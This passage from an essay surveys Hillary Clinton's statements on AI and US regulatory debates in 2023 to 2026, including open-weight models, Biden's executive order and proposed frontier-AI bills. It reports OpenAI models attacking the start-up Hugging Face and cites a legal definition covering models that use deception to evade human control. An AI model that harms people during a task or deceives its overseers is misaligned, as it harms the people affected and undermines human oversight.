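On 28 March 2024 Clinton spoke at an event on AI and that year's elections at Columbia University, where she teaches. She talked about deepfakes, which are fabricated videos or recordings of real people. She called the disinformation used against her in 2016 "primitive" by comparison, because viewers might be unable to tell deepfakes from real recordings. She also wanted Congress to change Section 230, the law that protects internet platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

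This warning was about elections, where a fake video might swing a close race but would not end civilization. It was better supported than the warning in the book, because Clinton had experienced a disinformation campaign and could name a law to change.

She also signed a joint statement on AI with other former foreign ministers. Blaze Media's *Hillary Clinton and others call for 'international cooperation' on artificial intelligence* quotes them calling AI "one of the most important policy challenges of our time". They wanted governments to move quickly towards cooperation, a general aim that could apply to almost any danger from AI.

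In September 2026 Clinton reportedly said that the United States should "enlist the Chinese" in regulating AI. The phrase comes from a news aggregator, and the original interview or speech is hard to trace, so her reasons are uncertain. The idea makes most sense for dangers that cross borders. The United States can retrain its truck drivers without China's cooperation, but American rules alone would give little protection against a dangerous system built in China. Each country also has a reason not to slow down if it expects the other to continue, an argument Musk had made about companies in 2017.

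Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, was due in Washington that month, and PBS News expected AI to be on the agenda (*A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation*, 2026). The full headline adds that each country sees the other as the problem, which fairly summarizes why enlisting the Chinese would be difficult.

### Reid Hoffman and open-weight models

Later in September Clinton and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, joined the argument over AI regulation. They may have done so at the Clinton Global Initiative, the Clintons' annual gathering of politicians, executives and charities, which met in New York on 22 and 23 September. The dates fit, but the venue is unconfirmed. Clinton Foundation's *MORE GLOBAL LEADERS AND ADVOCATES TO MOBILIZE FOR ACTION AT CGI* (2026) lists Hoffman as a featured participant and the risks of AI as an agenda item. The foundation's event page,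 *Clinton Global Initiative 2026 Annual Meeting*, includes a public session called "AI for humanity".

The easiest account to find is a hostile column by David Strom of the conservative website Hot Air, sarcastically titled *Hillary Clinton Explains AI Dangers, and I Am Persuaded Now* (25 September 2026). Strom paraphrases the pair instead of quoting them. By his account, they think that only the big AI companies are responsible enough to develop the technology and that open-weight models are the real danger.

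A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can make the model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download and alter.

Strom argues that rules against open-weight models would put a "moat" around OpenAI and Anthropic and create an oligopoly. His economic argument is plausible because a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford safety tests, lawyers and licences, but a small developer giving its model away may not be able to. He adds that open-weight models had played no part in the hacking incidents that people were using to justify regulation.

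The best-known of those incidents supports him. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts open models. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues*, Hugging Face couldn't use the leading American models to defend itself because their safeguards did not distinguish between attackers and defenders. It instead used a Chinese open-weight model, which had no such restrictions and ran on the start-up's own machines.

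But a model without restrictions would also help an attacker, and published weights can't be recalled. According to a reporter's notes from the Capitol in thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman said that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model behind the attack. Nobody could do that to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. So the incident shows that open-weight models can be useful in an emergency, but not that publishing the most capable ones is safe.

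Strom also suspects the motives of people who ask for such rules. He has a point about Hoffman, who sits on Microsoft's board. *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him as an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. His investments are a good reason to check his arguments, but they don't make open-weight models any safer. Musk and Altman had a similar conflict of interest when Clinton cited them in the book.

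How far Strom's criticism applies depends on what Clinton and Hoffman proposed. A ban on publishing model weights would have much of the effect he fears, but a testing requirement for only the most expensive models would fall mainly on the companies he accuses them of protecting. A reply from either of them is hard to find.

Strom rejects both the view that AI's spread is an "unalloyed good" and the view that it is "a likely existential threat". In 2017, Clinton had written only that AI "could one day" be such a threat, which is a weaker claim than the second view.

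### Whether policy makers kept up

On 30 November 2026 Clinton told the annual meeting of the Little Rock Regional Chamber, a business group in Arkansas, that America was not "stepping up to the plate" on AI guardrails (Platt 2026, headline). "Guardrails" could mean limits on chatbots for children, help for displaced workers or controls on superintelligence. Her complaint is essentially the one she made in *What Happened*, that government is behind on AI.

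In August 2018, less than nine months after Clinton told Hugh Hewitt she would have wanted a blue ribbon commission, Congress passed and Trump signed a law creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners concluded that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They were more concerned with China, weapons and the supply of skilled people than with losing control of a machine. Congress adopted some of their recommendations, but the commission had no power over any AI company.

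The government came closest to meeting her demand on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Using a Cold War law on defence production, he required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which was more than any model was then known to have used. They had to report their plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. In 2016 the White House had thought that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. The 2023 order included part of those fears in its legal definition of the models of concern, which covered any that could use deception to evade "human control or oversight".

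The order let the government find out about a dangerous model but gave it no general power to block one. Because it was only an executive order, the next president could also cancel it, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He and his party argued that it held back innovation.

Even someone who doubts that AI needs much regulation can see that as a step backwards by Clinton's standard. Officials can't keep up with a technology if they don't know what companies are building, and the reporting rule was a fairly easy way to find out. But the government kept its AI Safety Institute under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could still test models when companies agreed.

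In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote left states free to write their own rules but created no federal ones. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, had campaigned against the moratorium. In *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*, from the Arkansas Governor's Office, she called the vote "a monumental win for state leaders".

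After the attack on Hugging Face, campaigners demanded a congressional investigation. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated 31 July, complained that companies were building increasingly powerful systems "without legally binding standards for safety, security, transparency, or accountability". The White House preferred voluntary guidelines, which it was finalizing with the companies in early August, according to Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (2026). Such guidelines can help officials learn what companies are doing, but a company can ignore them when compliance becomes expensive.

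### Trump and the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes Trump's response the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He accepted that there should be some regulation but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". Two days later he called the opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy".

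Part of this argument is serious, because if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States may lose its lead without making anyone safer. But that is also a reason to seek an agreement with China, as Clinton reportedly suggested. And if the danger is a system that nobody can control, building it first offers no protection. Trump answered that this won't happen, but he gave no reason.

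His position may not be popular. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". The share who thought it almost certain was 17% among both Trump and Harris voters. People can tell a pollster this without acting on it, so the poll is poor evidence of how anyone will vote. Still, a candidate who talked about the rise of the robots in Iowa today would probably sound much less strange than Clinton's staff feared she would in 2016.

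Congress had not agreed on meaningful safeguards either, as PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) noted. *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026) reported in mid-September that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, thought Congress could put guardrails around "more consequential threats" without losing the country's lead.

By 4 December there were three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

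The proposals differ in how much they would demand of companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

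All three go well beyond what Clinton asked for in 2017. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Musk wanted, since inspectors working inside a laboratory would give the government the "insight" he had told the governors to seek first. Approval before release, as in Schiff's bill, would not be enough on its own. The model that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company that was still responsible for it, and a system that is dangerous in testing can do harm before anyone applies to release it. An 18-month delay is also a long time in a field where the leading companies release new models every few months.

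In September Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI. Fortune quoted him on safety, children and lost jobs, a wider range of problems than Clinton had covered in the book, but he made a similar complaint that politicians weren't ready. Kamala Harris has been more specific than Clinton. She warned in Seoul in October about loss of human control, according to The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026). She has also proposed a federal overseer and a treaty that would include China, according to NewsTalk 1320 KWHN's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026).

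### The men Clinton cited

Stephen Hawking died on 14 March 2018, six months after the book came out. The other three are still worried about AI, though about different things. Fortune reported that Musk and Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Both continued to run companies that compete to build advanced AI. Altman has also said he is open to mandatory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot", which leaves him free to oppose any particular bill. In his annual letter of January 2026, Gates was optimistic about AI overall but warned about its use by people with bad intentions and its disruption of the job market. He was especially concerned that a small group might use open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon. That puts him closer to the position Strom attributes to Clinton and Hoffman than to his own 2015 warning about superintelligence.
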